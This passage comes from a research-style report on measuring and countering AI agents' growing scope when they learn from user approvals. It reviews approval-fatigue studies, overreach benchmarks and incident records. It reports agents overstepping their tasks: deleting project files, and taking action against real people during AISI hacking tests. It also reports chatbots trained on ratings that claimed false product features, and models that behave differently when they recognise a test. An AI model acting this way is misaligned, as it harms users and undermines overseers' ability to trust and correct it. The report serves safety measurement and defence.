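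Approval may have risen because the agents improved, though. All four received updates during 2025, and a careful reviewer should approve better code more often and comment on it less. Approval tracked reviewers' experience more closely than the date, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since a better agent should also win more approval from new reviewers. The researchers say they cannot establish the cause.

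*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether people disagree with an agent less over time, as a sign that they are giving in to it. But people should also disagree less if the agent improves. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know which actions people should have refused.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93% and described the problem of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

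The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they do push back when they see a whole approach described in words. However, plans and requests aren't fully comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with and users may reject one only to refine it.

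In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

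These settings matter more than a single careless click because one decision can remove hundreds of later reviews. But some users may have had good reasons for choosing them, such as working in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

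Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the automatic one would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Both rates are far below the two-thirds rate needed for asking to break even in the ask-or-act example.

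The decline is less certain than the low overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest or had tasks with more routine requests. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group. Even if the decline is real, it happened within a session and might reverse after a night's sleep.

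The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. People might read more carefully when a command threatens their own project, but they should also be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with its automatic reviewer, so a low human catch rate supported its case. These are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but the numbers would have to be very wrong to reverse the comparison.

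### How the automatic reviewer works

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

In the version Anthropic first described, tools that only read or search run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Almost everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

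The classifier first runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reasons about the actions the first check flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The second sample is small, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

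In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, or treat approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. A careless approval can therefore affect what an agent may do later in the same session, even without any training.

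Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

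Auto mode also makes the third link harder to study. Once software decides most requests, researchers can no longer infer much about people's attention from a fall in the number of prompts they refuse.

### When people who don't program set the rules

Most of this evidence comes from software development, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

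The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Permission design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved at prompts | All overreach that ran |
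|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The 66.8% figure needs careful interpretation because people in the third group who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it. Those who did see prompts were probably more willing to approve. The last column includes everyone, and the group with standing rules still allowed the most overreach. Yan could not identify the reason.

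The rules blocked little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, though they couldn't have known that in advance. "Ask" is less cautious than it looks because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

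Users evidently considered the consequences before giving some approvals. In the group that decided every action, 88.2% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many people would be glad to have someone confirm their flight, and when a user understands such a request and agrees, the action comes within the agent's scope.

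Some approvals did contradict what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. In 56 cases, someone in the third group later saw a prompt to approve an overreaching action that they had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

The exercise took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. It shows that people often approve overreach when asked, but it does not show whether they approve it more often as they gain experience.

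### How people become careless

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that having three hours to deliver some work meant generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times.

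These answers suggest both causes in the ask-or-act model, fatigue and growing trust, but don't show which matters more. Deadlines are a third cause, and they don't depend on the number of prompts or the agent's record.

About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they reviewed requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. If they do, much of the decline in attention is on routine requests, which is a sensible way to save effort. But people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

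Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of those cases, the user was approving actions automatically. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt gave too little information.

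Approval prompts show commands instead of their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. When one user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file, the prompt displayed a dense line of shell code containing several commands. Anyone who gets dozens of such prompts a day learns that reading them is hard and rarely changes the answer.

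Strict protections can also lead people to turn them off. One programmer switched off deletion protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded when people discovered the damage, which corresponds to d in the ask-or-act model. Where the reports made this clear, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The real share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, since people don't report damage they haven't found. Still, much of the damage people report is obvious enough that they complain soon afterwards, even if they approved the action without reading it.

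According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

### Signs that users become more careful

Users can also become more careful when reviewing agents. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, and 63.6% of those surveyed said they looked more closely at unexpected requests.

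Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found something similar in an experiment with about 200 people. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which of their data it could share with various tools. For each item, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

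When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data. Part of this increase may be because only five questions included unnecessary data, which gave participants fewer chances to choose "always share". The results for "never share" are more convincing, because the proportion who chose it at least once rose from 68% when all the data was necessary to 78.8% when some was not, even though there were fewer questions.

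People can respond to an agent's mistakes by granting it less access, which works against the third link, but only if they recognise the mistakes. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. They had answered questions about privacy beforehand and saw a warning with every decision, so they were probably more alert than usual. The study tested how people respond to excessive requests, not whether one bad experience makes them more careful months later.

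### Predicting permissions from past approvals

Wu and colleagues also built a system that learns from a user's earlier decisions and answers later permission requests for them. This would reduce the number of prompts but make the quality of past approvals much more important.

The system gives a language model a short description of the user, including age range, familiarity with AI and attitude to privacy. It adds a list of the user's past decisions, each with the task, the data, the tool that requested it and the user's answer. A second program compares the user's answers with other people's and predicts how the user would respond to further requests. The system passes the predictions with the highest confidence to the language model as extra examples. The model then decides whether to allow a new request and rates its own confidence.

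The system's predictions matched users' answers 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. Users had allowed 69.3% of the requests in the data, so approving every request would have matched that share of their answers. The system matched only 66.9% of answers without any past decisions, but 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks. Its most confident predictions, which covered about a quarter of requests, matched 94.4% of the time.

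Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. This was a sensible precaution, because agreeing once isn't the same as giving permanent consent. But on average about 55% of participants' answers applied to a single occasion, so the tests left out many of the decisions people wanted to keep making themselves.

The accuracy figure measures how often the system agreed with the user, not whether the task needed the data. If Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, a program that approved every prompt would match their answers 97% of the time without blocking any dangerous commands.

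Careless approvals would also be easy to predict. Wu and colleagues found that their system worked better for people whose decisions were consistent across different areas of life. A user who approves everything without reading is completely consistent, so the system could be most confident when past answers reveal least about what the user wants. Acting only on confident predictions would not remove this problem. The system also learns from similar users, so one person's careless habits could affect what it allows for another.

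Once the system answers a request itself, the user cannot refuse it, so a mistaken pattern could persist for a long time. Wu and colleagues expect users to keep control and decide uncertain cases themselves. Salerno and colleagues argue more generally that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that someone wants the system to make the same decision in future.

### How much an approval reveals

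The same caution applies when a developer uses permission decisions to train an agent. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 proposed actions are overreach. Suppose users also mistakenly refuse 1% of the harmless ones.

An attentive user who catches 90% of the overreach refuses 45 of the 50 overreaching actions. Only about 0.5% of the actions this user approves are overreach, compared with 5% of all the actions the agent proposed. This user's approval is therefore good evidence that they wanted the action.

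A user who catches 13.6% of overreaching actions, as Anthropic's testers did, refuses seven of the 50 and approves the other 43. Overreach then makes up 4.4% of approved actions, so an approval is barely more informative than no answer. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, that share is 4.8%.

The careless user's refusals are still informative. Seven are correct and about ten are mistaken, so roughly 40% of refused actions are overreach, eight times the rate among all actions. But there are only 17 refusals among 1,000 decisions. If the developer counts every approval as a success, the training data will include 43 overreaching actions marked as things the user wanted.

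## Measuring whether an agent's scope is growing

Careless users approve overreach along with everything else, so a developer can't tell from approvals whether an agent is overreaching more than it used to. Measuring this requires counting unauthorised actions directly, then counting them again in later versions. Researchers have made a good start on counting these actions but have done much less to compare counts across versions, so most figures describe agents at a single point in time.

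### Setting traps for an agent

The folder with the forgotten database key comes from the Overeager benchmark, which Qu and colleagues released in May 2026. The benchmark contains 500 scenarios, each an ordinary request that an agent can complete without overreaching. The researchers ran them on 15 combinations of product and model, for about 7,500 runs.

Every scenario contains at least one trap, a fixed rule about something that must not happen. For example, one trap fires if .env.old is missing at the end of the run. A run counts as overreach if any trap fires. The researchers first tested each scenario on three scripted behaviours (cautious, moderate and overeager) and kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one.

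A trap can only catch actions that the researchers record, so they logged each run in two ways. One program intercepted shell commands, such as those that delete or move files. Another read the product's event log, because agents also have built-in tools that edit files without using the shell. The researchers also compared the files before and after each run. The logs could still miss a change that an agent made on a remote service.

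The results were scored with fixed rules and no language model. When people checked 50 of the runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules flagged and found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one of the 24 kinds of scenario, where a rule fired because the record of the final files was empty.

OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which ran with more permissive settings, overreached in 5.4% to 27.7%. The faulty kind of scenario added only about two percentage points to the permissive products' rates, too little to explain the gap. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks (74.8%) than the others, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less work.

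How often an agent overreaches in a test also depends on whether the request states what the user has authorised. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, each request had two versions, one with a passage stating this and one without. In Claude Code, GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%. A test that states the user's limits therefore measures whether an agent obeys stated limits, but real users often leave theirs unstated. A new version of an agent could get worse at inferring unstated limits without scoring worse on such a test.

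The 17-point rise is probably near the upper end of the effect, because the researchers chose those scenarios by hand. In the main benchmark, which also varied features such as the number of files, the gap between requests with and without a stated limit shrank to 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Results on the small set were also unstable. Without the passage, Claude Code running another model, MiniMax-M2.7, overreached in 21.1% of runs with one random seed and 6.6% with another. Three repeats of the full benchmark with GLM-4.6 gave rates between 11.4% and 12.8%, so the full set is a much better basis for tracking change.

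### A second benchmark reversed the ranking

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, describes a tool that searches for overreach more aggressively. The tool tested each of 20 combinations of product and model in 500 runs. It guaranteed each kind of scenario a minimum number of runs, then steered the rest towards the kinds that had caused the most overreach so far. It also added pressure to the scenarios, such as an urgent deadline or a tempting file. Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, and rates for individual combinations ranged from 4.80% to 57.20%.

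OpenHands was the safest product in the first benchmark but had the highest average rate in the second, at 36.16%. The table compares the results for Sonnet 4.6, which both studies ran in all four products.

| Product running Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager benchmark | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

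The fortyfold increase for OpenHands probably overstates how much more reckless it became. SNARE counts a run as overreach if the agent adds or deletes any unrequested file, even when no trap fires, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this includes changes a user would have accepted. The software can also add pressure by appending a phrase such as "Feel free to clean up anything else", which many people would read as permission. Of the 26 scenarios that triggered in at least 80% of the combinations that ran them, six gave the agent some form of explicit permission. Some of what SNARE counts as overreach may therefore be within the agent's scope.

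SNARE's rates measure how often researchers can provoke overreach, not how often it happens in ordinary use. SNARE is also awkward for tracking change, because its sampling would give old and new versions of an agent different scenarios. A developer could use SNARE to find revealing scenarios, then test every version on that same set.

Neither benchmark tested successive versions of an agent that had learned from its users, so neither shows that approval caused any of the overreach. SNARE's results suggest that the product has a large influence. Of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, 56% came from differences between products, 21% from differences between base models, and 23% from particular pairings of product and model.

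### Incidents in real use

Records of real incidents avoid the artificial conditions of benchmarks. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported failures from two databases into 12 types. They also separated cases where a person took part at each step from those where the agent led the work. Three of the types are relevant to scope, and an incident can belong to more than one type.

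| Type of failure | Incidents | Incidents where the agent led the work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond the current request | 261 | 91 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |

The 56 cases of drift cover much more than scope expansion. They include, for example, chatbots that picked up abusive language from users. The 44 cases of extended permissions are more relevant, though an agent can keep using an old permission without having learned anything. In those cases, the problem may be that nobody withdrew the permission.

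None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Wang and colleagues point out that the public record overrepresents severe harm, consumer products and stories in the English-language press, while failures that a company catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear. They also checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 overall. The databases don't record how much autonomy an agent had or how many actions it took after a person last intervened, so counts from different years would reveal little about whether agents had started to ask for approval less often.

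Even a detailed first-hand account has this limitation. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident of its own in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*. AISI had given agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills, so that they had the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to take sustained action against real people, which went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring.

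These agents had technical access but not the authority to use it, so their overreach would not have been visible in a log that listed only technical permissions. The incident shows that overreach occurred, but AISI would have to run earlier models on the same test to find out whether it had become more likely.

Developers can also build such tests from incidents. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then built tests from the failures. It found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

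### Why the overall check-in rate misleads

The obvious way to track an agent's scope is to count how often it asks the user a question. Suppose 80% of its tasks are low-risk, and it asks in 10% of them. The other 20% are high-risk, and it asks in 60% of those. It therefore asks in 20% of all tasks. The table shows three ways these rates could change.

| Situation | High-risk share of tasks | Asks in low-risk tasks | Asks in high-risk tasks | Asks overall |
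|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Users give it safer tasks | 10% | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| The agent asks less when risk is high | 20% | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| It asks less, and users give it riskier tasks | 40% | 10% | 35% | 20% |

The overall rate falls to 15% whether users give the agent safer tasks or the agent stops asking many of its most important questions, but only the second is a change in the agent. The last row is more worrying, because the agent has become much less careful while the overall rate hasn't moved. This could easily happen, since people who come to trust an agent are likely to give it more important work.

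A developer can correct for this by applying each version's rates to the same mix of tasks. If 20% of tasks are high-risk, the overall rates for the four rows are 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, which separates the cases where the agent changed from those where it didn't. Statisticians make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries whose populations differ in age.

The method works only if the developer sorts tasks by risk the same way for every version of the agent. If the newest version labels the tasks itself and has learned to treat old backups as rubbish, it may label their deletion low-risk. The high-risk column would then not show that the agent had stopped asking before deleting them. Using fixed rules, or a separate model that the developer doesn't update, would avoid this.

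It isn't always bad if the agent asks less often on high-risk tasks. Users may have started to state their limits in the request, or the agent may have learned to find the answer in a project's documentation. So the developer also needs to know what the agent did when it didn't ask.

### Comparing versions on the same work

The most direct comparison is to run an old and a new version of the agent through the same scenarios with the same permissions. Benchmark scenarios will do, but real conversations are closer to actual use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes removing identifying details from recent conversations and having a candidate model continue them. Applied to an agent, this method could show whether the new version deletes a file where the old one asked first.

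Replays have their own weaknesses. Once the new version does something different, the real user's later replies no longer fit, so the developer has to simulate the rest of the session or compare only the next step. The new version may also copy the old version's habits from the opening of each conversation. Few independent researchers can use the method, because OpenAI and other companies generally can't share users' private conversations with them.

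Replays also can't show what happens as an agent accumulates months of experience with new tasks. To measure that, the developer can keep a frozen copy of the agent, as Das and colleagues did in SEABench. The frozen copy gets the same new tasks but works in a sandbox where its actions have no real effect. Suppose that over six months the updated agent's rate of asking in high-risk tasks falls from 60% to 45%, while the frozen copy's falls from 60% to 55%. The frozen copy doesn't learn, so its five-point fall must come from changes in the tasks or the tools. The updates probably account for the other ten points of the updated agent's fall.

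This still wouldn't show that approval was responsible, because updates also teach an agent other things. To test whether it was, the developer could train a third agent on the same sessions with the approval signal removed. If this agent kept asking for permission in 55% of high-risk tasks while the one trained on approval fell to 45%, approval would be the likely cause. Meta made this kind of comparison in its chatbot experiment by varying only the weight on predicted hearts, but nobody has published one for an agent's permission requests.

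### Actions that users later reverse

Tests and sandboxes can't fully show what users want, so the developer should also track what happens to real actions after the session ends. For every action an agent takes without asking, the developer can log whether the user later restores the file, cancels the booking or undoes the edit. A month of follow-up could catch damage like the missing database key.

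But reversals, like refusals, also fall when users stop looking closely. Suppose that unwanted actions rise from 50 to 80 per 1,000 actions over a year, while the share that users find and reverse falls from half to a quarter. Logged reversals would drop from 25 to 20 per 1,000 actions, so the agent would seem to have improved.

To tell the difference, the developer could have careful reviewers examine a random sample of the actions that users left alone. If the reviewers found more unwanted actions while reversals fell, users would be catching fewer of them. The sample would also include deletions and messages that nobody can reverse, which otherwise look like successes.

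### Separating learning from wider permissions

For each action an agent takes without asking, the developer should also record what allowed it: the user's request, a standing rule, a company default, or an instruction the agent wrote. The record should include when any permission was given and what it covered. This matters more as automatic approval spreads, since a company can change the default for everyone in a day.

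With those records, the developer can test an old and a new version of the agent under both the old and new permissions. The figures in this example are invented.

| Overreach rate | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4% | 11% |
| New version | 5% | 14% |

Users see a rise of ten percentage points, from 4% to 14%. The new version alone accounts for one point and the new permissions alone for seven. The remaining two points appear only when the new version has the new permissions, perhaps because it has learned a habit that the old permissions blocked. A company that tested the new version only under the old permissions would have seen a rise of one point.

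Such combined effects seem to be common. In SNARE, GLM-5 overreached in 8.0% of runs inside Claude Code and 57.2% inside OpenHands, a far wider gap than most other models showed. Developers therefore can't measure the model and the permissions separately and add the results.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Running both versions on the same scenarios makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version overreaches in 50 of 500 scenarios and the new one in 60. If the developer had used two unrelated sets of scenarios, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

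If both versions run on the same scenarios, the developer can ignore those where they behaved alike and count only those where they differed. Suppose both overreached in 45 scenarios, only the old version in 5, and only the new one in 15. If the versions were equally prone to overreach, each of the 20 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Qu and colleagues used for their paired requests. With GLM-4.6, 13 of the 76 pairs differed, all in the same direction. The probability of this by chance is 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 1 in 4,000.

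Agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task, which weakens the test. Suppose only the old version had overreached in 25 scenarios and only the new one in 35. The totals could still be 50 and 60, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The developer can reduce this noise by running each scenario several times with each version.

The variety of scenarios also matters, because an agent tends to get similar results on variations of the same scenario. Qu and colleagues generated their 500 scenarios from 101 originals but treated every run as independent in their calculations. Their margins of error, about three percentage points either way for many results, are therefore probably too narrow.

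Severe overreach is much harder to track because it is rare. If an agent destroys something irreplaceable in one run out of 1,000, a developer who runs it 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing no cases. The developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Detecting that the rate had doubled to two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 separate runs of each version, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance threshold.

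Doing 47,000 runs would be expensive but possible. SNARE's 10,000 runs cost about $1,000 in model fees, so 47,000 similar ones would cost roughly $4,700. Writing enough different scenarios would probably be harder than paying for the runs. A developer can save effort by concentrating on situations where severe overreach is more likely, as long as they don't mistake the resulting rate for the rate in ordinary use.

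### When a model recognises the test

These comparisons all assume that agents behave in tests roughly as they do at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and simulated deployment, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. This problem may be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

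*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description and an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This suggests that what a model infers about the purpose of a test can affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test.

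A bias that affects two versions of an agent equally does little harm to a comparison between them, but the comparison can mislead if one version responds to the test more than the other. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which the author calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

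The new version was better in both conditions, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. The experiment used one artificial task and measured cheating, not overreach, so the figures may not carry over. Still, a developer who compares versions should check whether they respond differently to signs of a test. If they do, results from real use deserve more weight.

### Small changes that add up

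Developers usually compare a new version with the one it will replace. Suppose a company blocks any release that raises the overreach rate by more than three percentage points. Ten releases in a row that each raise it by one point would all pass, and the rate would go from 5% to 15%. The KL penalty has the same weakness if the developer resets π₀ in every round.

Frequent updates make this worse. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would allow 144 updates in a month. If each one raised the overreach rate by 0.05 percentage points, the rate would rise by about seven points over the month. Detecting a single 0.05-point increase from a starting rate of 5% would take around three million separate runs of each version. If the developer tested all 144 updates at the usual 5% significance level, about seven harmless ones would fail by chance, and engineers might learn to dismiss the warnings. A stricter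 threshold would not help much.

The total change is much easier to detect. In 500 scenarios, a version with a 5% rate would overreach about 25 times and one with a 15% rate about 75 times, a difference too large to be chance. The developer should therefore keep one early version and compare every later release with both that version and the previous release.

An early version becomes harder to compare with newer ones over time, because its tools may stop working and the newer versions may have seen the test scenarios during training. When the developer has to replace the scenarios, they can run the same versions on both the old and new sets for a while, so that later results remain comparable with earlier ones. Statistical offices link price indexes in a similar way when they change the basket of goods.

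Self-updating agents are even harder to track because each user's agent changes separately, so there are no common releases to compare. The developer could regularly copy a random sample of these agents, with their users' consent, and run the copies on a fixed set of scenarios. The developer would need to look at the worst results as well as the average, because a few agents might have become reckless while most stayed the same.

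## Ways to counter the selection

A developer who finds that an agent's scope is growing can intervene at any of the four links by changing what counts as approval, restricting what the updates act on, helping users review, or penalizing overreach that users miss. Limits that learning cannot change can also contain the damage if all four links remain intact. Nobody has published a test of these remedies against overreach in a deployed agent that learns from its users, so the evidence comes from small models, simulations and short studies with volunteers.

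### Judging an action after its consequences appear

Users may approve an action they didn't ask for because they rate it before they know what it did. In the folder example, the user gave a thumbs-up weeks before anyone missed the database key. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows people what would probably happen after an action before they rate it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on shopping chatbots. A simulated customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot could see which televisions had it. Chatbots trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation learned to claim features that the products lacked, so their ratings rose while their customers made worse purchases. In the hindsight version, a language model simulated the outcome of the purchase, and the customer learned whether the television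 met the requirement before rating the chatbot.

Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
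| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Even an inaccurate simulation can help. It can run without access to the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the prediction more favorable. For an agent, the developer's software might restart the project in a copy of the tidied folder and show the user that the project can no longer reach its database.

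In the ask-or-act model, hindsight raises d, the chance that the user discovers an overreach. If d rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of overreach the user must spot at the prompt for asking to break even falls from two thirds to one third. An agent whose user spots half would then learn to ask, and the user would be better off, but if the user spots only 17%, the agent would still learn to act without asking.

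The main difficulty is getting the feedback. A simulation may make the same mistakes as the agent, so a model that takes .env.old for rubbish will predict that deleting it does no harm. Waiting for real consequences avoids this, but few users will come back to rate a month-old session, and with updates as frequent as Cursor's, their feedback would describe an outdated version. A reasonable compromise would be to delay credit for deletions, purchases and messages, and to train on everything else immediately.

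### Quick approvals and useful questions

An easier option is to give less weight to approvals that arrive too quickly for the user to have read the request, although speed is a poor measure of care. Psychologists often model a decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when one option is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) therefore treat faster choices as signs of stronger preferences.

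Slow approvals can be careless too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time before reviewers submitted a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as they approved more code. The code may simply have waited longer in a queue.

A developer could safely discount only approvals given too quickly for anyone to have read the request. At four words a second, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read, so the developer should treat a "yes" after one second as weak evidence that the user wanted the action. The developer should not, however, lower the agent's reward for asking. A careless user says yes to about 99% of questions, so if a quick yes earned half the reward, an agent that asks would lose about 0.5 per question. This would strengthen the selection against asking, because an agent that never asks would lose nothing.

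Developers can also credit questions that changed the outcome. When the user replied "no, keep that one", the agent's question saved the database key, so the log should record a success. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a related measure called escalation precision, which is the share of referrals to a person in which the review changed the outcome or confirmed an approval that the rules required. Counting required confirmations matters because the answer to a necessary question is often yes.

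This credit would cover requests for permission as well as clarification, unlike rewards based on whether a reply helped the agent finish its task. But it works poorly with careless users. If they spot 17% of overreach and 5% of proposed actions are overreach, only one question in 118 leads to a correct refusal. The credit would then have to be about nine times the ordinary reward to make asking worthwhile. With a credit that large, an agent could gain by proposing unnecessary actions so that the user would refuse them.

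### Keeping permission out of the approval reward

Updates can act only on differences that the developer puts into the reward. A developer could use approval to judge the quality of the work and judge scope separately, so that a session with an unauthorised deletion gets no reward even if the user is pleased. The developer could also prevent approval from reinforcing the agent's decisions about whether to ask. Using predicted reactions only to select training data, as Meta did with its characters, is a weaker form of the same precaution.

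Salerno and colleagues found that fatigue and deadline pressure were behind many approvals, which is one reason for this separation. Some coding agents, including Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, already distinguish permission for one action from permission for a whole session. Training data could preserve that distinction by treating approval to delete one file as evidence about that file, and never as evidence that the agent may stop asking.

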